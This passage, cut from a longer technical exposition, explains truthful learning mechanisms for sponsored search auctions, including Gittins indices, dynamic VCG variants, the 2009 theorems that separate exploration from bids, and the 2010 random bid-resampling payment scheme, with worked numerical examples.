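If advertiser 2 paid 0.75 per click instead of 0.75 in advance, this particular problem would disappear, because an ad that gets no clicks would cost nothing. Per-click payment would not help when advertisers disagree about a rival's ad. Suppose advertiser 1 values a click at 1.50 and advertiser 2 still bids 1. The best plan is now to show ad 1 twice, for an expected 1 click. Advertiser 1 pays 1, the value that ad 2 would have earned alone, and has an expected profit of 0.50. If advertiser 1 bids below 4/3, the auctioneer tests ad 2 first, and advertiser 1 gets round 2 for free if ad 2 fails. Under the shared prior this is worth $0.5 \times 0.5 \times 1.50 = 0.375$, so bidding truthfully is better. But if advertiser 1 thinks that ad 2 will fail with probability 0.9, the low bid is worth 0.675, and advertiser 1 should bid low. Advertiser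 1's own CTR is not in dispute here, and charging it 1 per click would not change these figures.

*Hybrid Keyword Search Auctions* (Goel and Munagala, 2008) assumes that the search engine and an advertiser will normally disagree about the advertiser's CTR, because many keywords get few searches and typical CTRs are low. The auction lets an advertiser submit a bid $m$ per impression as well as a bid $c$ per click. If the search engine's CTR estimate is $q$, the advertiser competes with the larger of $m$ and $cq$. For example, if an advertiser values a click at 1 and knows its CTR is 5%, but the search engine estimates 2%, its per-click bid counts for only 0.02. It can instead bid 0.05 per impression, beat a rival at 0.03 and pay 0.03. Goel and Munagala proved that bidding one's true value in both forms is a dominant strategy whatever the search engine believes. The proof assumes risk-neutral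 advertisers who consider only the current round, so it does not cover how a bid affects what the auctioneer learns.

In *Multi-Armed Bandit Mechanisms for Multi-Slot Sponsored Search Auctions* (2010), the auctioneer uses new clicks to choose ads but calculates bills from CTR estimates it already had. The paper's definition of truthfulness explicitly requires each advertiser to believe that it will get the number of clicks those estimates predict.

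### Finding the best plan

VCG requires the exact best plan, and the number of situations a plan must cover grows very quickly with the number of ads and rounds. With 10 ads and 1,000 rounds, there are about $10^{40}$ possible final tallies of clicks and non-clicks.

John Gittins found a shortcut for one important case and published it with D. M. Jones in 1974. Suppose the auction never ends and a click $t$ rounds from now counts $\gamma^t$ times as much as a click now, where $\gamma$ is a *discount factor* between 0 and 1. Suppose also that the ads' CTRs are independent, so showing one ad teaches the auctioneer nothing about the others. Each ad then has a score, its *Gittins index*, that does not depend on the other ads. It is optimal to show the ad with the highest index in every round.

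To define the index, imagine that each showing of the ad costs a fixed fee $G$ and that one may stop for good at any time. The index is the highest fee at which it is still worth starting. For an ad with a known CTR it is simply the CTR. For ad 2 in the example, one would pay $G$ for a first showing, stop if there was no click, and otherwise continue forever at a profit of $1 - G$ per round. Starting breaks even when

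$$\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1-G}{1-\gamma} - \tfrac{1}{2}\,G = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad G = \frac{1}{2-\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma = 0$ the index is 0.5, the ad's average CTR. With $\gamma = 0.9$ it is 0.91, so the auctioneer should test ad 2 even against a rival with a known CTR of 90%. An uncertain ad's index is higher than its average CTR because the auctioneer can drop the ad if it does badly. The auctioneer multiplies each index by the bid to take bids into account.

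Gittins indices split one large problem into a smaller one for each ad, but the index policy is not always optimal for a campaign with a fixed number of rounds.

### Reports in every round

A single bid is enough if the auctioneer sees everything that matters after the auction starts. But an advertiser may privately learn things that affect the best plan, such as how many clicks lead to sales. Several economists and computer scientists therefore designed versions of VCG in which participants report in every period. In the basic form, the payments align each participant's interest with total welfare, as in ordinary VCG.

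*Optimal Coordinated Planning Amongst Self-Interested Agents with Private State* (Cavallo, Parkes and Singh, 2006) models participants whose private situation changes at random, such as taxi drivers who know their own location when a dispatcher assigns fares. In its simplest mechanism, each participant reports its situation in every period, and the planner pays it the total value the others just received. This makes honesty optimal but costs the planner $n-1$ times the total welfare. Subtracting a fixed charge, equal to the total value the planner expects the others to receive, brings each participant's average net payment to zero. The planner must compute that charge from the starting situation, since a charge based on later reports would give participants a reason to misreport.

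Cavallo and colleagues also applied the idea to a bandit problem in which each arm has an owner. The owners report their priors at the start, and in every round they report their current beliefs and Gittins indices. The planner picks the arm with the highest index. To bill owner $i$, it also simulates the auction without $i$, drawing the outcomes from the other owners' reported priors. In each round, every owner pays the simulated reward from its own run, and every owner except the chosen arm's receives the chosen arm's actual reward. The priors let the planner get around the no-simulation constraint, because it can draw random substitutes for the clicks it never saw. One simulated run per owner is enough to make the charges correct on average.

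Honest reporting in this mechanism is a *Markov perfect equilibrium*, meaning that at every point, whatever has happened so far, no owner can gain by lying if the others are honest from then on. This also requires the owners to know that the planner's models are correct. If the priors are vague, Cavallo and colleagues concede, the simulated charge may be "little better than a random guess" at what VCG would charge given everything the owners later report. The mechanism guarantees only that participants will not lose on average, as judged at the start.

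### The dynamic pivot mechanism

In *The Dynamic Pivot Mechanism*, Bergemann and Välimäki (2010) strengthened the guarantee by recalculating the charge each period from the latest reports. In their single-object auction, each bidder reports its current belief about how much it values the object. The bidder with the highest Gittins index wins the round, and the others pay nothing. Let $W_{-i}$ be the expected discounted value that the others could achieve without bidder $i$. Giving $i$ the current round reveals nothing about the others' values, so it only delays their best plan by one round, which reduces its value from $W_{-i}$ to $\gamma W_{-i}$. The winner therefore pays $(1-\gamma)W_{-i}$.

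With two bidders, this price is the rival's current expected value. The same logic applies without discounting in the two-round example, where advertiser 2 pays 0.50 in round 1 and another 0.50 if it wins round 2, which happens half the time. Its expected total payment is 0.75, as before. With more bidders, the price can exceed every rival's current expected value. Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$, ads 1 and 2 are as above, a third ad has a known CTR of 0.95, and all three advertisers value a click at 1. Ad 3 wins every round. Without it, the auctioneer would test ad 2 and switch to ad 1 if ad 2 did badly, a plan worth 7.25. Advertiser 3 therefore pays 0.725 per round, which is more than either rival's expected value of 0.50 because the plan includes the option to switch.

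The mechanism never pays bidders to take part, and after any history an honest bidder expects to do at least as well by staying as by leaving. Honesty is *periodic ex post incentive compatible*, meaning that if rivals report honestly, a bidder would not want to change its report even if it knew everyone else's current information. The bidder might still regret the report when new information arrives.

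This falls short of a dominant strategy. In the two-round example, suppose the probability that ad 2 is good is 0.4. Testing it is the best plan, worth 1.1 against 1 without the test. Advertiser 2 expects to lose 0.10 in round 1, where it pays 0.50 for 0.4 expected clicks, and to gain $0.4 \times 0.50 = 0.20$ in round 2. But if advertiser 1 is going to exaggerate its value in round 2 regardless, advertiser 2 cannot profit in that round, so it would do better not to report honestly in round 1. In their 2017 survey *Dynamic Mechanism Design*, Bergemann and Välimäki acknowledged that efficient dynamic mechanisms generally lack dominant strategies. Such mechanisms also depend on the exact probabilities with which information changes.

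Reporting beliefs removes one of the earlier difficulties. An owner who thinks ad 2 is good with probability 0.3 can report this, and the auctioneer will then show ad 1 twice, since testing ad 2 is worth only 0.95. But every bidder must still accept its rivals' reports as the true odds for the rivals' ads. Bergemann and Välimäki assume that the distributions of initial beliefs and the rules by which beliefs change are common knowledge.

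### The balanced team mechanism

The dynamic pivot mechanism leaves the auctioneer with a surplus. *An Efficient Dynamic Mechanism* (Athey and Segal, 2013) instead makes the participants' payments sum to zero, which matters more to partners in a joint project than to a search engine that sells space. In its *balanced team mechanism*, everyone reports their private information in each period. A participant whose new report raises the others' expected future value receives the amount of the increase, and one whose report lowers it pays the amount of the decrease. The others share the cost or the proceeds.

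For example, suppose the two-round example concerns sales, which only advertisers can see, instead of clicks. Before round 1, advertiser 1 expects 0.25 from round 2. If advertiser 2 reports a sale, it keeps the space, advertiser 1's expectation falls to zero, and advertiser 2 pays advertiser 1 0.25. If advertiser 2 reports no sale, advertiser 1's expectation rises to 0.50 and advertiser 2 receives 0.25. If advertiser 2 claimed a false sale, it would pay 0.25 for a worthless showing. If it hid a real sale, it would receive 0.25 instead of the 0.75 left from a sale worth 1 after the payment. Both reports are equally likely, so the payments average zero and advertiser 1 loses nothing on average by financing them.

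That last step needs a shared prior, since the payments average zero only if the participants agree on the odds. Honest reporting is a *perfect Bayesian equilibrium*, meaning that it is optimal on average for a participant if the others are honest and the participant's beliefs about them are consistent with the prior and with what has happened. This is weaker than the periodic ex post condition. Participants may also do worse than if they had stayed out.

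*A Robust Efficient Dynamic Mechanism* (Csóka, 2021) showed how fragile this equilibrium can be with three or more participants. In its example, a project brings Blue and Red either 1 or 4 each and costs Green 6, so it is worth doing only if both Blue and Red get 4. Each round, Blue and Red report the probability that their own figure will be 4. If Blue lowers its report, the project becomes less likely, which reduces the others' expected net cost. Blue therefore receives twice the drop multiplied by Red's *previous* report. If Blue and Red alternate together between reporting 1 and 0, each receives 2 when the reports fall and pays nothing when they rise, because the other's previous report was then 0. The other participants bear most of the cost. Blue and Red don't need to conspire, since once one of them starts, the other gains by joining in.

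Csóka repaired this by updating the reports one at a time and charging each participant for the effect on it alone, but his 2021 mechanism still required publicly known starting beliefs. *Prior-free Collusion-proof Dynamic Mechanisms* (Csóka, 2025) drops that requirement, so each bidder has to be right only about itself, but the guarantees are lower. In its example, three bidders compete for one object, with values uniform between 2 and 14, uniform between 5 and 11, and exactly 8. A bidder who honestly reports its own distribution and then its own value is assured of an average of 3.67, 3.17 or 2.67 respectively, even if the other two collude against it. These guarantees total 9.50, while the highest value averages 9.94.

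## 2009: deterministic truthful mechanisms must keep exploration apart from bids

At a conference in July 2009, two papers studied what an auctioneer can achieve without a shared prior if honest bidding must be exactly optimal, whatever users click on. Babaioff and colleagues measured the loss of welfare, and Devanur and Kakade measured the loss of revenue compared with VCG payments. Working independently, the two groups arrived at almost the same mechanism and showed that the loss must grow at least like $T^{2/3}$, whereas an auctioneer facing honest bidders can keep it to about $\sqrt{T}$.

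### Wrong estimates that bids cannot change

In the running-estimates auction, advertiser 1 gained by bidding low because its bid changed what the auctioneer learned about ad 2. Suppose instead that the auctioneer freezes its CTR estimates before it sees any bids. In the earlier example with bids of 1.00 and 1.50, let the frozen estimates be wrong:

| | Bid per click | True CTR | Frozen estimate | Score |
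|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertiser 1 | 1.00 | 10% | 8% | 0.08 |
| Advertiser 2 | 1.50 | 5% | 6% | 0.09 |

Advertiser 2 wins and pays $0.08/0.06 = 1.33$ per click, a profit of 0.17 on each. Neither advertiser can gain by lying about its value. Advertiser 2 would pay the same price with any bid above 1.33 and would lose the space with a lower bid. Advertiser 1 would have to bid more than $0.09/0.08 = 1.125$ to win, and would then pay 1.125 each for clicks worth 1.00.

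Because of the errors, the auctioneer shows the worse ad and loses 0.025 of value per impression. Its expected revenue is $0.05 \times 1.33 = 0.067$ per impression, compared with 0.075 under VCG with the true CTRs.

Devanur and Kakade's proof covers any positive weights $w_i$ that do not depend on the bids. The auctioneer shows the ad with the highest score $w_i b_i$ and charges, per click, the second-highest score divided by the winner's weight. This price is the lowest bid at which the winner would still have won, so the usual second-price argument applies for every click realisation. The auctioneer needs only the bids, the weights and the winner's clicks to compute the bill.

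*Truthful Learning Mechanisms for Multi-Slot Sponsored Search Auctions with Externalities* describes such an auction as VCG with weighted bidders. The auctioneer multiplies advertiser $i$'s share of the total value by $w_i/\mu_i$ and maximises the resulting sum. VCG stays truthful as long as bids cannot change these multipliers. The multipliers are unknown because they depend on $\mu_i$, but $\mu_i$ cancels out of the price per click.

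### Testing first and selling afterwards

An auctioneer can obtain estimates that do not depend on bids by testing every ad equally before it uses the bids. Babaioff and colleagues' version has four steps:

1. Every advertiser submits its bid.
2. The auctioneer shows each ad $m$ times in a fixed rotation, free of charge, and counts the clicks $c_i$.
3. It picks the ad with the highest $c_i b_i$ and shows it in all remaining rounds.
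4. For each click in those remaining rounds, the winner pays the highest $c_j b_j$ among its rivals, divided by its own $c_i$.

The test rounds have to be free because an ad gets the same number of test clicks $c$ whatever its advertiser bids, so Myerson's formula gives a payment of $bc - \int_0^b c\,du = 0$. Devanur and Kakade let advertisers change their bids every round, and noted that some might then bid only while showings are free, so their mechanism chooses the free rounds at random. It also uses upper confidence bounds to estimate click-through rates, and runs a new auction in each round after the tests.

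To bound the regret, let $v_{\max}$ be the highest possible value per click. The test phase lasts $nm$ rounds and loses at most $v_{\max}$ in each. After it, every estimated CTR lies within

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{8 \ln T}{m}}$$

of the true one, except with a probability too small to matter. Suppose the auctioneer picks ad $i$ although ad $j$ is the best. Ad $i$ had the higher score, so $(\mu_i + r)\,b_i \geq (\mu_j - r)\,b_j$. With honest bids, this means that each showing of ad $i$ loses at most $r(v_i + v_j) \leq 2rv_{\max}$. Altogether,

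$$R(T) \leq v_{\max}\left(nm + 2T\sqrt{\frac{8 \ln T}{m}}\right)$$

plus a negligible term. More testing raises the first part and lowers the second. They are of the same order when $m = n^{-2/3}T^{2/3}(\ln T)^{1/3}$, and the regret is then of order $n^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, up to logarithms.

For two ads and a million rounds, this formula gives about 15,100 tests per ad. In the example with CTRs of 10% and 5%, testing ad 2 reduces welfare by about 380 out of a possible 100,000, and the auctioneer then almost certainly picks ad 1. The revenue loss is larger because all 30,200 test rounds are free. VCG would collect 0.075 per round, or 75,000 in total, so the free rounds lose about 2,270 in revenue.

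The auctioneer does not shorten the tests even when the bids make the outcome obvious. If advertiser 2 bid 0.01 instead of 1.50, ad 2 would still get its 15,100 showings, which would reduce welfare by about 1,500.

### Which allocation rules are truthful

Babaioff and colleagues proved that this waste is unavoidable for a large class of mechanisms. Their theorem uses two properties of an allocation rule, both of which must hold for every click realisation.

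A rule is *pointwise monotone* if an advertiser that gets a round would still get that round if it bid higher. This is stricter than ordinary monotonicity, which concerns only the total number of clicks.

A round is *influential* if, for some bids, changing whether the user clicked in that round would change which ad runs in a later one. A rule is *exploration-separated* if the bids have no effect on which ad runs in an influential round. In the test-first mechanism, only the test rounds are influential, because the auctioneer ignores later clicks when choosing ads. UCB1 is not exploration-separated, because it keeps updating its scores using clicks from rounds where the bids affect which ad runs.

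For two advertisers, the theorem covers allocation rules with these features:

- They are *deterministic*, meaning that the auctioneer makes no random draws.
- They are *scale-free*, meaning that multiplying all bids by the same number changes nothing. Bidding in cents instead of dollars, for example, has no effect.
- They are *non-degenerate*, which means roughly that a choice made at one bid also holds for a small range of bids around it.

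For such a rule, there are information-feasible payments that make the mechanism ex-post truthful and *normalised* if and only if the rule is pointwise monotone and exploration-separated. Normalised means that an advertiser's payment goes to zero as its bid does. The result holds whatever the auctioneer's objective, such as welfare or revenue.

The non-degeneracy condition excludes rules in which a click affects the allocation only at one exact bid. Suppose there are two rounds and the higher bidder gets both, but if the bids tie, ad 1 gets round 1 and keeps round 2 only if the user clicks. This rule is not exploration-separated, yet truthful payments exist, because changing the allocation at a single bid does not change the integral in Myerson's formula.

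With more than two advertisers, the exact condition is weaker. Bids may affect which ad runs in an influential round, but an advertiser whose later showings depend on the click in that round must not be able to change the ad shown by raising its bid. Babaioff and colleagues call such rules *weakly separated*. A weakly separated rule is also exploration-separated if it is scale-free, non-degenerate and pointwise monotone and satisfies *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. This last property means that a change in one advertiser's bid never moves a round from one rival to another. The 2009 theorem was stated for rules that meet these extra assumptions, and the 2013 version of the paper states the general condition separately from them.

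### Why the payment would need an unseen click

The proof for two advertisers generalises the earlier two-round example, in which the payment for ad 1 depended on whether a user would have clicked on ad 2.

Suppose a rule is not exploration-separated. Then the ad shown in some influential round $t$ depends on the bids. With advertiser 2's bid fixed, say that ad 2 runs in round $t$ when advertiser 1 bids a low amount $b$, and that a click on ad 2 would then change which ad runs in a later round $t'$. At some higher bid $b^+$, ad 1 runs in round $t$ instead.

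Now let advertiser 1 bid $b^+$. The auctioneer shows ad 1 in round $t$ and never learns whether the user would have clicked on ad 2. Advertiser 1's payment includes the integral of its clicks over all lower bids, including those near $b$. At a bid near $b$, the auctioneer would have shown ad 2 in round $t$, and the user's response would have determined whether ad 1 was shown in round $t'$. If the user in round $t'$ would have clicked on ad 1, the unseen response changes ad 1's total clicks at that bid by one. Non-degeneracy ensures that this happens over a whole range of bids, so the integral changes too.

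An opposite effect at other bids cannot cancel the change. Suppose that, near $b$, ad 1 gets round $t'$ only if the user ignores ad 2 in round $t$. The effect is reversed at a bid $x$ if ad 1 gets round $t'$ there only if the user clicks on ad 2. If $x$ is higher than $b$ and the user ignores ad 2, raising the bid from $b$ to $x$ loses ad 1 the round. If $x$ is lower and the user clicks, raising the bid from $x$ to $b$ loses it. Pointwise monotonicity rules out both cases. Truthfulness therefore requires different payments for two click realisations that the auctioneer cannot tell apart, so no information-feasible payment rule can make the mechanism truthful.

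Pointwise monotonicity is necessary for a similar reason. Suppose an advertiser would lose round $t$ if it raised its bid from $b$ to $b^+$. At $b^+$, its payment depends on the clicks it would have received at $b$, including a possible click in round $t$, but the mechanism cannot observe that click because the ad does not run in that round.

The converse also holds. Under an exploration-separated rule, the influential rounds show the same ads at every bid, so the auctioneer has seen every click that could affect its later choices. It can therefore calculate which rounds an advertiser would have won with a lower bid. By pointwise monotonicity, the advertiser also won those rounds with its actual bid, so the auctioneer saw whether the user clicked. It can then compute Myerson's payment exactly.

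### How much welfare this costs

Babaioff and colleagues then proved that every deterministic, exploration-separated rule has a worst-case regret of at least order

$$v_{\max}\, n^{1/3}\, T^{2/3}.$$

The test-first mechanism is thus as good as any rule of this kind, up to logarithmic factors. Ignoring constants and logarithms, for a million rounds and a fixed number of ads, its $T^{2/3}$ regret is 10,000, compared with 1,000 for the $\sqrt{T}$ regret of an ordinary bandit algorithm.

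In a million-round auction with two ads and bids of at most 1, distinguishing a CTR of 50% from one of 51% takes on the order of 10,000 showings. Under an exploration-separated rule, this evidence can come only from rounds in which the choice of ad does not depend on the bids.

Suppose the rule shows one of the ads in 10,000 such rounds. If both CTRs are 50% and that ad's advertiser bids 0.50 against a rival's 1, each test loses 0.25, for a total of 2,500. Now suppose the rule tests both ads much less than this, both advertisers bid 1, and one ad has a CTR of 51% while the other's is still 50%. The auctioneer cannot tell which ad is better, so in at least one of the two possible cases the rule shows the wrong ad in a sizeable share of the million rounds. Each mistake loses 0.01, so the total is again in the thousands. With $T$ rounds, the same argument uses a CTR difference of $T^{-1/3}$,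 and both losses are of order $T^{2/3}$.

UCB1 avoids this dilemma because it tests an ad many times only when each test adds little regret. An exploration-separated rule must choose its tests without regard to the bids, so there are always bids for which those tests add a lot of regret.

The contrast is greater when one ad is clearly the best. Suppose its value per impression exceeds the runner-up's by $g$ times the highest value per click. UCB1's regret is then of order $(n/g)\log T$. Babaioff and colleagues proved that if the worst-case regret of an exploration-separated rule grows no faster than $T^a$, for some $a < 1$, then its regret with a gap of $g \leq 1/4$ is at least of order

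$$g\,T^{2(1-a)-e}$$

for every $e > 0$, however small. A rule with the best possible worst case, $a = 2/3$, therefore pays almost $gT^{2/3}$ even in easy cases. An auctioneer could accept a worse worst case to do better in easy ones. With $a = 3/4$, the bound for easy cases falls to about $g\sqrt{T}$, but over a million rounds $T^a$ rises from 10,000 to about 32,000.

These bounds apply to all truthful deterministic mechanisms with two advertisers that meet the mild conditions above. A separate argument gives a $T^{2/3}$ bound without the scale-free condition. With three or more advertisers, the proofs also assume independence of irrelevant alternatives, and in 2013 Babaioff and colleagues still listed as open whether the bounds hold without it.

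### How much revenue this costs

Devanur and Kakade compared the auctioneer's revenue with what VCG would collect if it knew the CTRs, which is the second-highest value per impression in every round. They proved that a truthful auction with two advertisers loses at least order $T^{2/3}$ in the worst case, and that testing first limits the loss to $n^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ with $n$ advertisers, up to logarithmic factors. The usual loss without truthfulness is $\sqrt{T}$, and they call the extra factor of $T^{1/6}$ the "price of truthfulness". This factor is 10 at a million rounds and about 32 at a billion.

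The proof divides rounds by whether advertiser 1 could win them. If it could win a round by bidding high enough, a click on ad 2 in that round cannot affect whether ad 1 runs later, for the reason given above. If advertiser 1 could not win the round with any bid, neither advertiser pays for it. The auctioneer therefore earns nothing in any round it uses to learn about ad 2.

Suppose ad 1 has a CTR of 100% and a bid of 0.50, while ad 2 has a bid of 1 and a CTR of either 49% or 51%. Over a million rounds, the auctioneer either gives away thousands of them to learn ad 2's CTR or risks showing the less valuable ad much of the time.

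Devanur and Kakade also proved the bound for auctions that charge only at the end, and for auctions that fail to be truthful with some small constant probability over the clicks. So the kind of guarantee that Gonen and Pavlov claimed does not avoid the bound if the rule is scale-free.

An auctioneer that shows the right ad in every round can still lose revenue by charging the wrong price. *Improved Online Learning Algorithms for CTR Prediction in Ad Auctions* (Feng, Liaw and Zhou, 2024) gives an example with two ads that both have a CTR of 0.5 and values of 1 and 2. If the auctioneer overestimates the winner's CTR as 0.8, it charges too little per click, and its expected revenue drops from 0.50 to about 0.31.

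Errors in estimated CTRs can also raise revenue. Feng and colleagues study an auction that ranks and prices ads by upper confidence bounds on their CTRs, with advertisers who care only about the current round. The auctioneer's revenue loss is at most about $\sqrt{T}$. If values never change and one ad is clearly the best, the auctioneer earns more than it would from VCG with known CTRs, by an amount proportional to $T$. It rarely shows the runner-up, so it keeps overestimating the runner-up's CTR, which raises the price the winner pays. For advertisers who plan ahead, Feng and colleagues propose free tests followed by a sale that uses these optimistic estimates, and again find revenue above VCG's when there is a clear winner. These results are consistent with those of Devanur and Kakade, whose hard cases involve tied or nearly tied ads.

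Another option is to freeze only the payment estimates. *Contextual Procurement Auctions with Bandit Learning* (2026) sets payments using test data that do not depend on bids, but selects winners with an upper-confidence-bound rule. Honest bidding is then approximately, but not exactly, optimal.

### Several ad slots

Search pages usually have several ad slots, and a click depends on both the ad and its position. *Multi-Armed Bandit Mechanisms for Multi-Slot Sponsored Search Auctions* extended the 2009 theorem to this case. If any ad can have any CTR in any slot, a truthful rule must keep an advertiser in the same slot when it raises its bid. This is because a user might click on an ad in the second slot but not in the first, so the advertiser could lose a click by moving up.

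A bid can then affect whether an ad appears, but not which slot it gets. Suppose there are two slots, and a third advertiser bids so little that ads 1 and 2 should almost always fill them. Their order cannot depend on their bids, so there are always bids and CTRs for which it is wrong most of the time, and the regret grows in proportion to $T$.

The result is better when an ad's CTR is an ad factor multiplied by a known slot factor. The 2010 paper simulated a test-first auction with four ads and two slots, and the worst-case regret closely followed $\frac{17}{3}T^{2/3}$. *Truthful Learning Mechanisms* proved a revenue loss of at most order $n^{1/3}K^{2/3}T^{2/3}$, up to logarithmic factors, for $K$ slots. In its model, users read down the page and may stop after any ad, and the auctioneer knows how likely they are to reach each slot. Each test round shows $K$ ads at once, so the auctioneer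 can shorten the test phase as $K$ grows.

The same paper considers the reverse case, in which the auctioneer knows how attractive each ad is but not how likely users are to reach the lower slots. The auctioneer can still choose the best outcome by ordering the ads by value per view, whatever those probabilities are. It can't compute the VCG charges, because they depend on how much the other ads lose by moving down a slot. Even so, every ex-post truthful mechanism loses revenue in proportion to $T$.

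The loss disappears if truthful bidding only has to be optimal on average over the clicks. Suppose users click on ad 2 with probability $q_2$ once they see it. The probability of a click on ad 2 in the second slot is then $q_2$ times the unknown probability that a user gets that far. Counting each such click as $1/q_2$ gives an estimate of the unknown probability that is correct on average, and the auctioneer can use this estimate in the VCG charge without any testing.

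However, an advertiser can lower an individual bill by bidding more. In the paper's example, three ads compete for two slots, with click probabilities of 0.5, 1 and 1 and values per click of 4, 1 and 0.5. If a user clicks on both ads shown, advertiser 2 pays 0.50 when it bids its true value of 1. If it bids 3 instead, it takes the top slot and the auctioneer pays it 1.

### What the 2009 theorems leave open

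The theorems apply to deterministic mechanisms that are truthful for every click realisation. Babaioff and colleagues showed that the $T^{2/3}$ bound still holds if the auctioneer picks an exploration-separated rule at random, provided that bidding honestly is optimal whichever rule is drawn. The bound does not cover mechanisms in which honesty is optimal only on average over the draws. Mechanisms with randomised payments of this kind appeared in 2010.

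The theorems also do not cover truthfulness on average over the clicks. Devanur and Kakade left open whether similar bounds hold in that case, and expected a proof to need substantially new techniques. Babaioff and colleagues gave a reason to doubt that such bounds exist. If a rule is monotone in expectation, the auctioneer can make it truthful on average with almost no extra regret by occasionally showing ads at random instead.

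The two-round example from 2008 shows how this works. There, advertiser 1's expected payment had to be $\mu_1 + \mu_1\mu_2$, and the auctioneer had no data on $\mu_2$ because it had shown only ad 1. Suppose that with probability 1% it ignores the bids and picks a random ad in each round, and that it charges nothing otherwise. Within the random 1%, a click on ad 1 in round 1 has probability $\mu_1/2$. A click on ad 1 in round 1 followed by a click on ad 2 in round 2 has probability $\mu_1\mu_2/4$. The auctioneer charges advertiser 1 198 for the click in round 1, and another 396 if the click on ad 2 follows. The average payment is then

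$$0.01\left(\frac{\mu_1}{2}\times 198 + \frac{\mu_1\mu_2}{4}\times 396\right) = 0.99\,(\mu_1 + \mu_1\mu_2),$$

which is exactly right for a rule that runs 99% of the time.

An honest advertiser pays nothing in at least 99% of auctions, but may receive a bill of 594 for a single click worth 2. Making random showings rarer reduces the welfare loss but raises the bills accordingly. In longer auctions, the payment contains products of many CTRs, and the possible bills become far larger. As of 2013, Babaioff and colleagues did not know whether a deterministic mechanism could be truthful on average over the clicks and still match the regret of the best bandit algorithms.

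## 2010 to 2015: random changes to the bids replace the payment calculation

In the 1% lottery above, random showings supply the missing data, but an honest advertiser risks an enormous bill. In 2010 Babaioff and colleagues showed how to make payments correct on average from a single run without ever charging an advertiser more than its bid for each click. Before running the allocation rule, the auctioneer occasionally lowers an advertiser's bid at random to see what happens at a lower bid, which is the information Myerson's formula requires.

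### The procedure

The auctioneer chooses a *resampling probability* $\delta$ between 0 and 1 and starts from any monotone allocation rule.

1. Each advertiser $i$ submits a bid $b_i$.
2. For each advertiser separately, the auctioneer keeps the bid with probability $1-\delta$. Otherwise it draws $\gamma$ uniformly from $[0,1]$ and replaces the bid with $b_i\gamma^{1/(1-\delta)}$, which is lower.
3. It runs the allocation rule once on the resulting bids.
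4. An advertiser that received $C_i$ clicks pays $b_iC_i$ if the auctioneer kept its bid, and $b_iC_i\left(1-\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$ if the auctioneer lowered it.

The second amount is negative, so the advertiser receives a payment of $b_iC_i\left(\frac{1}{\delta}-1\right)$. Both amounts use the bid that the advertiser submitted, and the auctioneer needs only the clicks it observed to compute them.

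### Why the average payment is correct

Under Myerson's formula, an advertiser pays $bA(b)$, the full reported value of its clicks, minus the integral of $A(u)$ over all lower bids $u$. That integral equals $b$ times the average of $A(u)$ for $u$ drawn uniformly between 0 and $b$. So the auctioneer could, with probability $\delta$, replace the bid with such a random $u$, run the rule, and refund $b/\delta$ for each click. Dividing by $\delta$ makes the expected refund equal the integral, since the bid is replaced only with probability $\delta$.

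This simple version fails because the auctioneer now runs an altered rule $\tilde A$, which sometimes uses a lowered bid, and the refund has to match the integral of $\tilde A$ rather than that of the original rule. Suppose a single bidder wins an item whenever the bid passed to the rule is at least 1. With $\delta = 0.1$, a bidder who bids $b > 1$ wins with probability $1 - 0.1/b$ and pays 0.90 on average. Raising $b$ increases its chance of winning but not its average payment, so it should bid as high as it can.

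Babaioff and colleagues solve this by repeating the random step. After replacing the bid with $u$, the auctioneer treats $u$ as a newly submitted bid: it keeps $u$ with probability $1-\delta$, and otherwise draws a new number between 0 and $u$, and so on. Once the first draw has produced $u$, everything happens exactly as if the advertiser had bid $u$, so the advertiser receives $\tilde A(u)$ clicks on average. Since $u$ is uniform between 0 and $b$, the average refund is

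$$\delta \cdot \frac{b}{\delta} \cdot \frac{1}{b}\int_0^b \tilde A(u)\,du = \int_0^b \tilde A(u)\,du,$$

as Myerson's formula requires for the altered rule. The altered rule is also monotone, because for any given random draws a higher bid leads to a bid at least as high after step 2.

The exponent $1/(1-\delta)$ lets the auctioneer replace the whole sequence of draws with a single draw, $\gamma$. Each lowering multiplies the bid by a uniform random number, whose negative logarithm has an exponential distribution with mean 1. The process stops after each lowering with probability $1-\delta$, so the negative logarithms of all the multipliers add up to an exponential variable with mean $1/(1-\delta)$. The negative logarithm of $\gamma^{1/(1-\delta)}$ has the same distribution.

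### One bidder and a threshold of 1

Suppose the bidder in this example bids 2 and $\delta = 0.1$. A lowered bid of $2\gamma^{1/0.9}$ still wins if $\gamma$ is at least $0.5^{0.9} = 0.5359$.

| What the auctioneer does | Probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the bid of 2 | 0.9000 | Bidder wins and pays 2 |
| Lowers it to 1 or more | 0.0464 | Bidder wins and receives 18 |
| Lowers it below 1 | 0.0536 | Bidder gets nothing and pays nothing |

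The bidder wins with probability 0.9464. Its expected payment is $0.9 \times 2 - 0.04641 \times 18 = 0.9646$.

Myerson's formula gives the same figure. A bid $u \geq 1$ wins with probability $1 - 0.1u^{-0.9}$, and the integral of this probability from 1 to 2 is $2 - 2^{0.1} = 0.9282$. The payment is therefore $2 \times 0.9464 - 0.9282 = 0.9646$. Under the original rule, the bidder would be certain to win and would pay 1.

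More generally, a bid of $b \geq 1$ costs $0.9\,b^{0.1}$ on average. If the bidder's value is $v$, the slope of its expected profit is $0.09\,b^{-1.9}(v-b)$. This is positive for bids below $v$ and negative for bids above it, so bidding $v$ maximizes expected profit.

### The two-round auction with the unseen click

The procedure also sets payments for the 2008 two-round auction, where no deterministic payment rule works. Advertiser 1 bids 2, advertiser 2 bids 1, and the higher bidder's ad is shown in round 1. If ad 1 gets two clicks, the correct payment is 1 or 2, depending on whether the first user would have clicked ad 2.

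Let $\delta = 0.1$ and, for simplicity, suppose that the auctioneer never alters advertiser 2's bid.

- With probability 0.9, the auctioneer keeps the bid of 2. Ad 1 gets two clicks and advertiser 1 pays 4.
- With probability 0.0464, it lowers the bid but not below 1. Ad 1 gets two clicks and advertiser 1 receives 36.
- With probability 0.0536, it lowers the bid below 1 and shows ad 2 in round 1. If the user ignores ad 2, ad 1 gets one click in round 2 and advertiser 1 receives 18. If the user clicks, ad 1 does not run and no money changes hands.

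The average payment is 0.96 if the user would have ignored ad 2 and 1.93 if the user would have clicked on it. These are the correct payments for the altered rule. The auctioneer usually keeps the bid, and then the advertiser pays 4 either way. The difference comes entirely from the rare runs in which the auctioneer shows ad 2 and sees whether the user clicks.

### The effect on welfare

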